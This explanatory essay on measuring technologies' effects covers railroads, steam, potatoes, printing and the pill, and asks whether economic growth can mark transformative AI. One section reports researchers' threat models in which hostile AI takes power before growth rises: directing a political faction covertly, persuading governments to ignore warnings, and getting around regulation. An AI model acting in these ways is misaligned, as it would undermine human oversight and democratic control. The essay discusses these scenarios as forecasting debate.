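Fogel's method counts only the gains from cheaper transport. Paul David objected that cheap transport also lets other industries produce on a larger scale and so at lower cost. He suggested that the full benefit could be ten times the social saving, but he gave no examples. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears could buy and manage stock on that scale only because it could ship goods to scattered customers quickly and reliably. Fogel's method also leaves out any part railroads might have played in moving an economy from farming to industry, because it assumes that people would have shipped the same goods without railroads.

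A new railroad in one county also affects other counties. It might give distant farmers a cheaper route to a city, or expose merchants on a river to competition. Simply comparing counties that had railroads with counties that did not would miss these effects. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) therefore calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used these routes to estimate each county's market access. This is roughly the population of all the places a county could trade with, where a place counts for less if goods cost more to send there.

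In the 2013 version of their study, Donaldson and Hornbeck found that when a county's market access rose by 1%, its farmland became about 1.1% more valuable. They estimated that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64%. Extra canals would have prevented only 13% of that loss, and better country roads 20%, so Fogel's imagined canals were a much poorer substitute than he had supposed. Swisher also questions the imagined network in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*. He models which canals profit-seeking companies would have built from 1830 to 1861 if railroads had been impossible, so the historian doesn't have to choose them.

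A 64% fall in the value of farmland implies a much smaller percentage fall in output, since farmland was only one source of income. The estimated loss rose sharply when Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg extended the market-access method to manufacturing. A summary of their working paper by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago puts the loss without railroads at 25% of GDP in 1890, or about $3 billion, compared with earlier estimates of 3.2% or 2.7%. Railroads returned 43% a year to society on the capital invested in them, and railroad companies received only 8% of that return.

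The difference arises because Fogel's method assumes that prices equal costs throughout the rest of the economy, while Hornbeck and Rotemberg allow for factories that charge well above their costs or cannot borrow enough to expand. Suppose such a factory turns each extra $100 of labour and materials into goods worth $130. If a railroad brings new customers and the factory uses another $1,000 of inputs, the country gets $1,300 of goods for them. The extra $300 does not appear in the social saving, which includes only the cheaper freight. In a perfectly efficient economy there would be no such gain, because the inputs would produce goods worth $1,000.

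Much of the larger benefit credited to the railroads therefore came from partly making up for defects in American markets. The same railroads would have been worth less in a country with easy credit and fierce competition. The estimate also depends on how wide the gaps between value and cost were. Leunig mentions a related calculation for Britain in the late 1990s, in which imperfect competition among firms that use transport raised the benefits by only about 10%. That calculation covers a different economy and a narrower effect, but it gives some reason for caution about an estimate almost eight times as large as the higher of the earlier ones.

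### Steam before and after 1830

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to find out how much steam contributed to British growth. This method divides growth in output among its sources:

growth of output = (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of labour) + productivity growth

Productivity growth is the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional capital and labour. To estimate steam's contribution, Crafts added the growth from more steam power per worker to the growth from cheaper steam power.

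His figures for factory and mine engines between 1870 and 1910 show how this works. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain used 9.659 million horsepower, so the social saving was £37.67 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds about 0.05 points a year, bringing the total to 0.14.

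Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table shows how many percentage points each contributed to yearly growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
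| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to growth during the Industrial Revolution as historians usually date it. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam only caught up with water power in 1830, when each supplied 165,000 horsepower. Steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital at the time. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, and water was often cheaper. The high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed only 5 pounds. Steam had its largest effect about a century after Watt's patent.

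These figures leave out benefits that spread to other activities. Crafts argues that such benefits were negligible before 1850, because inventors had originally developed the major textile machines for other forms of power and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to become industrial centres. Later, the Corliss engine, which supplied power more smoothly and efficiently, may have helped factories grow larger and cluster together. Counting such effects would probably strengthen his conclusion about timing. But the railroad estimates grew considerably when economists looked beyond cheaper freight, so his totals for the later nineteenth century may well be too low.

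These estimates could also be too high, because growth accounting doesn't subtract what investors would have earned by putting their money into something other than steam. Fogel held that a new technology should get no credit for the normal return on that money, only for the productivity gain. On this stricter view, steam's contribution in 1850–1870 falls from 0.41 to 0.21 percentage points.

The total also depends on what counts as part of the technology. Crafts (2003) left steamships out of a draft of the paper and got a total of 0.21 for 1870–1910 instead of 0.31. Counting only stationary engines would give 0.14. All three figures are reasonable, given slightly different definitions of "steam".

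### Potatoes and population

Potatoes may have had a large effect on population size. They came from South America and became a common field crop in Europe around 1700, then spread through the rest of the Old World. In eighteenth-century England, an acre of potatoes supplied about three times as much energy as an acre of wheat, barley or oats. Half an acre could feed a family of five.

A rise in population after 1700 could have many causes, and hungry, growing populations may also have been quicker to adopt the crop. Nunn and Qian (2011), in *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization*, avoided relying on who actually planted potatoes. They measured how much land in each of 130 Old World countries had a suitable climate and terrain, and compared population growth before and after 1700. This design is close to what economists call difference-in-differences. In simplified form,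 their equation is:

log population = β × log(suitable land) × after + country effects + period effects + controls

"After" equals 1 for dates after 1700 and 0 for earlier ones. Country effects remove lasting differences between countries, and period effects remove changes common to all of them. The controls include suitability for older crops, elevation and tropical climate. The coefficient β measures how much more the population grew, once potatoes had arrived, in countries with more land suitable for them.

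Nunn and Qian estimated that 1% more land suitable for potatoes meant 0.032% more people. The logarithm of Old World population rose by 0.90 between 1700 and 1900, and they calculated that it would have risen by 0.66 without potatoes. By their calculation, potatoes account for 26% of population growth. They also account for 34% of the increase in the average share of people living in cities, which rose from 1.79% to 5.81%. In Nunn and Qian's most conservative estimates, both contributions are about a quarter.

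When Nunn and Qian reran their analysis as if potatoes had arrived centuries earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if potatoes were the cause. They also found that French soldiers from villages with land fully suited to potatoes were about half an inch taller after the crop was introduced.

The main difficulty is that Europe was especially well suited to growing potatoes and was also pulling ahead of other regions for unrelated reasons. Villalobos and Sevilla (2023), in *Potatoes*, repeated the analysis and found that comparing countries only with others on the same continent lowered the share of population growth attributed to potatoes from a quarter to a sixth. They still considered the main finding broadly correct.

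Neighbouring countries resemble each other, so 130 countries provide less independent evidence than 130 unrelated cases would. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables with realistic geographical patterns. Without a correction for those patterns, 38% of the comparisons looked statistically significant. They also re-examined 30 published studies that linked modern conditions to the distant past, and only two remained significant at the usual 5% level. Nunn and Qian applied a correction, which made almost no difference, but Conley and Kelly found that corrections of that type can still produce too many false positives. Villalobos and Sevilla had drawn some reassurance from earlier work by Kelly, but he then told them that he no longer trusted its method.

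Using a comparison between countries to estimate a world total also requires assuming that people did not move from places with poor potato land to places with good land. Such migration would widen the population gap between those places without increasing the total, so the estimate would count migrants as population growth caused by potatoes. A sixth to a quarter is still a striking estimate for one crop, but it is less certain than the reported decimals imply.

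### When shares of credit do not add up to one

The potato's share of population growth depends on whether the same estimate is expressed in logarithms or in people. Nunn and Qian's 26% is a share of the rise in the logarithm of population. Their figures imply that the Old World had about 600 million inhabitants in 1700 and 1,470 million in 1900, and would have had 1,160 million in 1900 without potatoes. The difference of about 310 million people is 36% of the increase.

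If we instead remove every other cause of population growth and keep the potatoes, the population in 1900 is about 760 million. The other causes therefore account for about 710 million people, or 81% of the increase. The two shares add up to 117% because potatoes and the other causes multiplied each other's effects, so the people who depended on both are counted in each share.

The problem is most extreme when causes are jointly necessary. Suppose output rises from 100 to 150 only if a country has both an efficient engine and cheap coal. Removing either one eliminates the whole gain of 50, so each gets 100% of the credit, and the total is 200%. The opposite happens with perfect substitutes. If a country has both a canal and a railroad, and either is enough to raise output to 150, removing one changes nothing. Each therefore gets 0% of the credit, even though output would have stayed at 100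 with neither.

One way to make the shares add up is a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. It averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors might arrive. Under this method, the engine and the coal each get half the credit, and potatoes get credit for about 27% of the population increase. The division is fair, but it no longer describes what would have happened without the technology, since removing the engine would still eliminate the entire gain.

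The shares in growth accounting add up to total growth only because its formula assigns every part of growth to one source. Even then, Crafts notes that the weights for productivity gains in different industries sum to more than 1. For example, the steel in a locomotive counts in both the steel industry's output and the price of the locomotive, and better steelmaking lowers costs at both stages.

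If, as Mokyr argues, the Industrial Revolution needed scientific knowledge, skilled artisans and tolerant institutions together, then removing any one of them might have prevented it, and each could pass the test of having "precipitated" it. But if water power could have done most of steam's work before 1830, removing the steam engine would have changed little in those decades, so the revolution's most famous machine would fail the test.

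### Changes that leave no bend in the curve

Some important effects might not appear on a chart because the line would continue as before. A disaster could have stopped a great improvement that was about to begin, or a technology could have prevented a collapse. Muehlhauser calls the first case an "invisible" trajectory change and doubts that any have occurred.

His main reason, as with Heron's steam engine, is that industry seems to have needed several conditions at once, so a disaster could have prevented an earlier revolution only if all the other conditions were already in place. He adds that many events before 1760 seemed momentous but changed the trends far less than they changed later, which suggests that some conditions were usually missing.

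That is a decent argument against lost revolutions, but a much weaker one against averted disasters. If a catastrophe also needs several conditions, a single technology might prevent it by removing just one of them. Muehlhauser thinks that preventing a large-scale nuclear war would very probably do far more for human well-being than curing cancer, even though it wouldn't change any of the lines on his charts.

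Potatoes may be a milder example. In Nunn and Qian's estimates, population began to respond soon after 1700, but the growth of cities followed fifty to a hundred years later. One explanation they offer is that the extra food at first supported more people instead of making people richer. If so, income per person would have stayed nearly flat while the crop fed millions more people.

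## Can economic growth serve as the measure?

"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" is too vague to settle a bet, so several researchers have replaced it with a growth rate. Statistical offices already publish growth rates, and people who otherwise disagree can agree on whether output doubled. But a society can change enormously while output grows slowly, sometimes because the growth comes later and sometimes because the way economists calculate output doesn't capture the change.

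### Three numerical thresholds

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, needed a definite event to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AXRP podcast, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. An economy that doubles every 25 years grows by about 2.8% a year. At ten times that rate, 28%, it would double in less than three years.

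De Long's figures show that growth in output per person accelerated roughly tenfold after 1800, but only as an average over two centuries. Growth was much slower in the early decades, so the Industrial Revolution meets a tenfold standard only if it is defined broadly enough to include the later growth.

Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) quotes a longer version of Cotra's definition, which assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Software can therefore qualify before it is widely used, even if customers are slow to adopt it or regulators restrict it. But this version is much less precise, because no statistic measures what unused software would have produced.

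In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for how suddenly AI "takes off", or goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Output would then grow by an average of 19% a year for four years before it grew by 100% in a single year. The test requires no estimate of normal growth and no judgement about which technology caused the change.

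A takeoff that counts as slow can still be fast by ordinary standards. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of machines that can replace people in any job and whose output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when the machines go from producing as much as humanity to producing three times as much. Four years before they matched human output, the machines produced about 1% as much as people did. If human output also grows a little over those four years, the economy doubles in that time, before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow.

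In a note for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo applied Christiano's four-to-one ratio to all of history. Only two doublings of world output were too abrupt to count as slow, one between 10,000 and 4000 BC and the other between 4000 and 3000 BC. By this standard, the spread of farming was sudden, even though it took millennia, and the Industrial Revolution was gradual. The early figures, mostly from De Long, are very uncertain.

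If these estimates are roughly right, farming also passes Cotra's test, though it would not have met a threshold for output per person. At the growth rate before farming, world output would have taken about 45,000 years to double. Over the next ten thousand years, it doubled about every 1,800 years, more than twenty times as fast.

*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical rate, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the remainder in the growth accounting that Crafts used for steam. RAND, a research organisation, separates it from the other two sources of growth in output per hour, better-qualified workers and more equipment. A boom in building data centres would therefore not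 meet this definition unless the economy also got more out of its workers and machines.

| Threshold | What must grow faster | Growth rate required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | World output | 28% a year, if the usual rate is 2.8% |
| Christiano, slow takeoff | World output | 19% a year for four years, before any year of 100% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Total factor productivity | 3% to 5% a year, if the usual rate is 1% |

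These standards are very different. AI could triple productivity growth and still leave output growing by well under 10% a year, far below Cotra's threshold. "At least three to five times" is also an ambiguous minimum, because AI that quadruples productivity growth may or may not qualify.

Economists who expect a great deal from AI disagree about whether it will meet such thresholds. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could make growth about ten times faster. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence is unwarranted. In the summer of 2026 the growth economist Charles Jones wrote that AI would likely be "the most transformative technology of the modern era". Yet he expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects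 of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Jones can hold both views if "transformative" refers to the eventual effect, or to something other than growth.

### Losing control before growth rises

Kokotajlo accepts that AI may eventually speed up growth enormously, but he objects that this may happen too late for growth to be a useful measure. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster cares most about what Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects people to lose this influence gradually rather than on a single day.

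Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Kokotajlo thinks that anyone who expects them to arrive together must show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. He lists nine kinds of scenario in which the point of no return comes before faster growth.

AI could gain political power before it accelerates economic growth. To accelerate the world economy, AI has to do a large share of ordinary work more cheaply than people, but a system that directs a political faction from behind the scenes could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Taking power can also be quicker, since new products need factories and years of testing, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Hostile AI might not even need to conquer anything if it could persuade governments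 to ignore the few researchers warning about it.

In other scenarios, something keeps AI out of the economy. For example, rival superpowers might hoard their best systems. The LessWrong copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, adds AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation could hold AI back until it is powerful enough to get around the rules. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises a similar possibility for housing and medicine, and proposes looking for whatever statistic would have shown computers replacing typists.

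Not all of these scenarios count against Cotra's definition. Hoarded or heavily regulated AI would still qualify under her proviso if it would be profitable to use everywhere. The million-dollar political adviser might not qualify, because it would be too expensive for most work. That case is the more serious problem for her definition, since the technology could determine who governs without meeting it.

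Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not accelerate much until about 1850. He thinks that by 1700 it was already clear whose culture and people would dominate the world, and that non-Europeans could do little to change that.

Christiano replied that European growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year, a rate that doubles a population in 500 years. At that rate, a population would have grown 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but common estimates of growth in that period are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that the output of the leading countries is a better guide than the world total, because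 growth would accelerate there first.

Christiano's reply works better for 1700 than for the earliest conquests. The estimates of English productivity described above show no growth before about 1600, and by then Spain had held Mexico and Peru for decades. But Spain owed much of its success to smallpox and local allies rather than technology, so the conquests are a doubtful guide to how far a new technology can shift power before it raises output.

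Most comments on the LessWrong copy were friendly, and Matthew Barnett's strengthened the argument. He pointed out that major technologies can even reduce output at first, while firms pay to reorganise, and cited a textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who later shared the 2025 economics prize with Mokyr. Another reader suggested that hostile AI might build things without paying anyone, in which case its activity would never appear in the national accounts.

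In the essay, Kokotajlo also answers some objections. One is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that noticeably faster growth, by which he means 9% a year or more, might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that those tasks could well include enough to make a disaster possible. But he accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a considerably better indicator than world output, since investors can respond before the products spread.

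Christiano remained unconvinced. He expects AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products, so they could boost the economy in the months or years before much better systems arrive. He also finds the point of no return hard to define, because it depends on what people could still have done. If nobody was ever going to act, it may have passed long before the technology existed. If governments could act with unprecedented political will, he thinks annual growth would probably exceed 100% before it was too late. Yudkowsky, in their 2021 exchange "Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff speeds", instead imagines growth staying near 5% until a catastrophe.

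Kokotajlo makes a good case that nobody should rely on growth as a warning. His claim that the point of no return will probably come first is less persuasive, because listing nine possibilities does not show how likely any of them is. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at perhaps 25%. He gave a 10% chance to a takeover that comes before growth because politics or war is easier than commerce, and said he had made up both numbers on the spot.

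### How abundant goods lose their weight

Suppose that the technology does spread through the economy, and quickly. Measured growth can still be low. Economists cannot add tonnes of wheat to hours of haircuts, so they weight each good by how much people spend on it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the formula for consumption:

growth = (share of spending on good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of spending on good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

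In a hypothetical economy with two goods, output of one doubles every year and output of the other grows by 1%. As the fast-growing good becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it.

| Share of spending on the fast-growing good | Its contribution | Contribution of the slow-growing good | Measured growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 points | 0.5 points | 50.5% |
| 25% | 25 points | 0.75 points | 25.75% |
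| 10% | 10 points | 0.9 points | 10.9% |
| 5% | 5 points | 0.95 points | 5.95% |

Measured growth falls from about 50% to about 6%, even though production of neither good has slowed. If the price of the fast-growing good falls by 60% a year relative to the other, its share drops just below 5% after thirteen years. By then people consume 8,192 times as much of it as they did at the start.

The share falls only because the price drops faster than the quantity rises. If the relative price halved each year while the quantity doubled, people would keep spending nearly half their money on the good, and measured growth would stay near 50%. The result therefore depends on how much people want more of a good they already have plenty of.

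Economists also have to choose which year's prices to use. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines people who buy three units each of apples and brass at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and they buy fifteen units of it and still three of apples. Output grows by 200% at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but by only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

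John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, concluded that real output mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He guesses that the price of a transistor has fallen at least a trillionfold since 1960. The transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars at 1960 prices, but at recent prices they are worth only what the chip costs. He once considered the smooth growth of American output, roughly sixfold since 1960, fairly strong evidence that AI would progress smoothly too. He now thinks it is almost no evidence of how smoothly AI will progress, because statisticians would calculate output after a leap in AI using prices from after the leap.

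He acknowledges that in 1996 American statisticians stopped using a single year's prices. They now calculate growth between each pair of neighbouring years using prices from both years, and link the results in a chain. For the apples and brass, this gives growth of about 102%. Chaining makes a big difference over longer periods. In the thirteen-year example, total output rises about 4,100-fold at the opening prices and 1.2-fold at the closing ones. Linking the yearly growth rates, each weighted by spending at the start of the year, gives about 15-fold. A chained index would therefore show a surge in the early years, which would remain in the historical figures even after growth had fallen back to 6%.

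Some readers thought the falling weight was correct. One commenter on *What do GDP growth curves really mean?* argued that transistors did more important work in 1960, when they helped plan moon missions, than they do now in phones playing short videos. The same commenter pointed out that a standard measure of nuclear fusion performance had once improved faster than computer chips, with almost no benefit to society. Another argued that if people placed a high value on having more of a good, its price would fall slowly and it would keep its weight in the index.

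That is a good defence of the index as a measure of what a little more of each good is worth today, but a weaker defence of using it to judge how much a technology has changed life, because the first few units may have mattered far more than the latest ones. Wentworth mainly wanted to know whether smooth output implies smooth technological progress, and the commenters' point about value does not show that it does.

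### More inventions and slower growth

Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks there is a more basic problem than the choice of prices. The index measures prosperity properly if everyone wants goods in the same proportions, however rich they are, but people want different proportions as they get richer. Elon Musk, for example, spends a much smaller share of his money on basic calories than a starving person does.

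In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, so they are better off. But as they get used to plentiful food, they spend more and more of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, measured output falls below what it would have been if nobody had invented them, even though people have the same amount of food in both cases.

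A new technology could therefore lower growth by creating desirable things whose supply grows slowly. Trammell also describes an economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet measured growth never changes. Old books already work a little like this. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they want, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

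Trammell accepts that countries with higher output per person are usually better places to live, and that richer centuries have usually been better than poorer ones. But he denies that the same holds between possible futures. Suppose production of each new kind of good grows more slowly than production of the ones before it, so that an economy with one good grows by 5% a year and an economy with five goods grows by 1%. At any moment, the richer of two countries with the same technology can buy more of everything. But people would still be better off in the future with five goods, even though its economy grows more slowly.

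Measuring output at old prices would not solve the problem. Wentworth thinks that output at 1960 prices gives a reasonable idea of how strange today would look to someone from 1960. Trammell's counterexample is a world whose oceans turn into orange juice. At the old price of juice, output would rise enormously, but people near the coast would just have free orange juice.

Trammell does not conclude that growth will be slow. If robots could make everything, including more robots, he thinks growth six or seven orders of magnitude faster than today's would be a natural central estimate. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. He bases this on the octopus, which can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. But he gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, holds growth to no more than ten times its current rate. Even with full automation,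 he thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it stays below that level. Together these give even odds:

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Cotra's threshold is also ten times the current rate. Trammell thinks we are probably approaching the biggest technological and economic transformation of all time, but he gives roughly even odds that growth will never exceed that threshold.

### When growth is enough, and when it is needed

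Very fast growth is sufficient evidence of a transformation if it lasts and economists measure it with up-to-date weights. At 28% a year, output multiplies almost 500 times in 25 years. Trammell notes that a gap of about that size is, in a sense, larger than the one between subsistence and a middle-class life today. A short boom is much weaker evidence, because a country rebuilding after a war can also grow quickly for a few years. However long growth lasts, we can't tell from it alone which technology caused it.

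Growth is necessary evidence for claims about output, such as that AI will multiply incomes or make public debts easy to repay. An economist who predicts either can't explain away a decade of 2% growth by pointing to free software. The historical evidence is less clear for the broader claim that a technology matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Total output grew much faster after both, but output per person barely rose with farming. Trammell's examples also show how a future change could be as large as either while the index hardly moved.

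Economic growth is neither a sufficient nor a necessary measure for questions about power and control. Suppose world growth rises from 3% to 6% while AI spreads. That could happen because machines are making many goods almost free, because they are helping somewhat in most industries, or because a few governments are keeping the best systems for their armies. Telling these cases apart would require looking at what the machines do and who commands them.

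## How can effects outside output and population be measured?

Printing, the contraceptive pill and nuclear weapons often appear on lists of the most important inventions, but few people would list them for making the world richer or more populous. Printing changed what people could read, the pill let young women have sex with little fear of pregnancy, and nuclear weapons changed what a war between great powers could destroy. Economists have measured some effects of printing and the pill by comparing places that got them at different times. That approach fails for nuclear weapons because they also affect countries that have none.

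### Printing and the growth of cities

Gutenberg set up his press around 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, notes that economists have found no sign of printing's effect in figures for overall productivity or income per person. The conventional explanation is that the book trade was very small. Suppose people spent 0.1% of their income on books after the price fell. The same books would have cost 0.3% at the old price, so the social saving by Fogel's method would be 0.2% of income, too little to notice in early modern statistics.

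Dittmar looked for benefits outside the book trade. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, taught young men entering commerce. Later manuals explained interest, exchange rates and profit shares, and the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, so moving them about 360 kilometres added 20% to their price. Merchants in a town with its own press could therefore learn these skills more cheaply than merchants elsewhere.

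Few cities have usable wage records from the period, so Dittmar took population growth as a sign of prosperity. Cities that had a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities. They did not grow significantly faster between 1400 and 1500, when most did not yet have a press or had only just got one.

Printers might still have chosen towns that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Casting durable type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony. Printers kept it a trade secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. Most early printers had learned the craft from Gutenberg's circle, so towns near Mainz tended to get presses sooner. Distance from Mainz predicted growth after printing began but not before. When Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice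 or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect.

This method raised printing's estimated share of city growth in the sixteenth century from 18% to 68%. Dittmar suggests that the 18% figure may be too low because the presence of a press is a crude measure of a town's print culture, but he acknowledges that cities near Mainz may have had more to gain than others. The 68% figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no effect on a city's size to a tripling.

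As with the potato estimates, migration could make both shares too high. Early modern cities grew only because migrants arrived, and some of those migrants might otherwise have gone to a town with no press. Both shares could also be too low. If cheaper books had helped every European town equally, print cities would have had no advantage, and Dittmar's method would have shown no effect from printing.

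Printing also did harm that may have offset some of its economic benefits. Presses spread the ideas of the Reformation, and the religious wars that followed emptied many flourishing German cities. Before adjusting for other differences, print cities led by about 20 percentage points over the sixteenth century but by only 7 over the three centuries to 1800. Dittmar says we can't treat these wars as outside shocks, since printing helped cause them.

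### Did the press make texts reliable?

City sizes reflect commercial gains at best. In the sixteenth century, most of the advantage from printing went to ports, and in other cities it was small and statistically insignificant. This is consistent with printing helping merchants, but it provides little evidence about religion or science, where historians have made the largest claims for printing.

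In an early article offered as tentative speculation, Elizabeth Eisenstein described an "invisible revolution" in the late fifteenth century. She developed the argument in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new errors with every copy, but a press could print many nearly identical books. Scholars in different cities could compare the same page, correct it and build on one another's work. Eisenstein traced effects on religion, scholarship and the sciences, though she called printing one agent of change among several.

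The historian Adrian Johns (2006) rejects her starting point. In a review of David McKitterick's work on early printed books, he argues that people achieved uniformity gradually, over a long time, and that the press was only one cause. McKitterick had shown in great detail how early printing introduced variation between copies, and readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries worried that presses were multiplying errors. By this account, many of the effects people associate with Gutenberg took centuries to appear, for reasons at least as much cultural as technological.

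Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns's *The Nature of the Book* finally discredited Eisenstein. He disagrees, and thinks the case for a printing revolution is even stronger than she made it, despite the problems with her thesis.

Eisenstein and Johns disagree largely about what deserves credit for reliable books. If such books needed both presses and careful correctors, each could be right about the factor they emphasise. Korean printers were using movable metal type by 1377 without any upheaval like the Reformation, which supports Johns's view that the machine alone doesn't determine the result. But the comparison is loose, because Korea also had a different script, market and government. Historians could test how uniform early books were by counting variants between copies of the same edition, but even a perfect count would not show how much a uniform astronomical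 table mattered to astronomy.

### The pill and differences between state laws

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. By 1965, 41% of married American women under thirty who used any contraception were taking it. Single women had to wait longer, because until the late 1960s no state allowed doctors to prescribe it to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent, and in most states people remained minors until 21. States then lowered the age of majority or gave minors more medical rights, but in different years.

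In *The Power of the Pill*, Goldin and Katz (2002) used these differences to study when college graduates married. Women born in the same year could get the pill at 18 in some states but not in others, and which states allowed this early seemed to have little to do with the strength of their women's movements. Goldin and Katz compared the share of women who married before 23, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected everyone born in a given year. Access at 18 lowered the share by about 2 percentage points, and access by 17 lowered it by about 3. The overall share fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and the early 1950s, so legal access accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the decline.

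Goldin and Katz theorized that the pill could change women's careers in two ways. A woman starting a long professional training no longer had to choose between abstinence and the risk of a pregnancy that might end her training. Couples could also put off marriage without putting off sex, so a woman who finished law school at 26 would find more men still single. Later marriage would help even women who never took the pill, but it could hurt some women with poorer career prospects, who might become less sought after as wives.

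Women's share of first-year law students rose from 10% in 1970 to 36% in 1980. Goldin and Katz had no data linking individual women's access to the pill with their later careers, so they compared national averages for women of different ages in three censuses. They estimate that the pill accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 points of a 1.7-point rise in the share of college-educated women working as lawyers or doctors. This evidence is much weaker than the comparison between states, because women who had access to the pill at college also grew up with a revived feminist movement and new laws against discrimination. Goldin and Katz found feminism the hardest of the rival supply-side explanations to assess.

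### The later disputes

Even the evidence on marriage depends on how researchers read old statutes. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, compared four studies and found that they gave different dates for when unmarried teenagers gained access to the pill in 35 states. Her dates differed from Goldin and Katz's in 27 states, and she attributed most of the discrepancies among the studies to errors rather than ambiguous laws. She also separated the legalisation of abortion from minors' right to consent to it, because states often granted minors that right at about the same time as access to the pill.

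With these changes, the pill had little or no effect on early marriage or motherhood. Legal abortion that minors could consent to reduced the share of women who gave birth before 19 by 5.0 percentage points and the share who married before 19 by 5.5 points. Myers suggests that the pill made pregnancy less likely for sexually active teenagers, but that more teenagers began having sex, so the number of pregnancies changed little. *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers 2017), the published version of the study, again attributes the delays in marriage and motherhood to abortion and suggests that the pill fuelled the sexual revolution.

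Martha Bailey's *Erratum/Addendum* corrects coding errors in her earlier study and still finds that early access to the pill delayed motherhood. *The Multigenerational Effects of Legal Access to the Pill on Infant Health* (Noghanibehambari, Slusky and colleagues, 2026) also finds signs of postponed childbearing. It estimates that the grandchildren of women who gained access as minors weighed 12 to 16 grams more at birth, with the gains mostly in Black families.

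The evidence on education and pay is weaker. In *Legal Access to Reproductive Control Technology, Women's Education, and Earnings Approaching Retirement*, Lindo, Pineda-Torres and colleagues found that women with early access to the pill had slightly more schooling, but the difference was not statistically significant using Myers's dates. These women were about 5 percentage points more likely to hold a job covered by Social Security in their late twenties and early thirties, though some may only have moved from jobs it did not cover. By their fifties they earned no more than other women.

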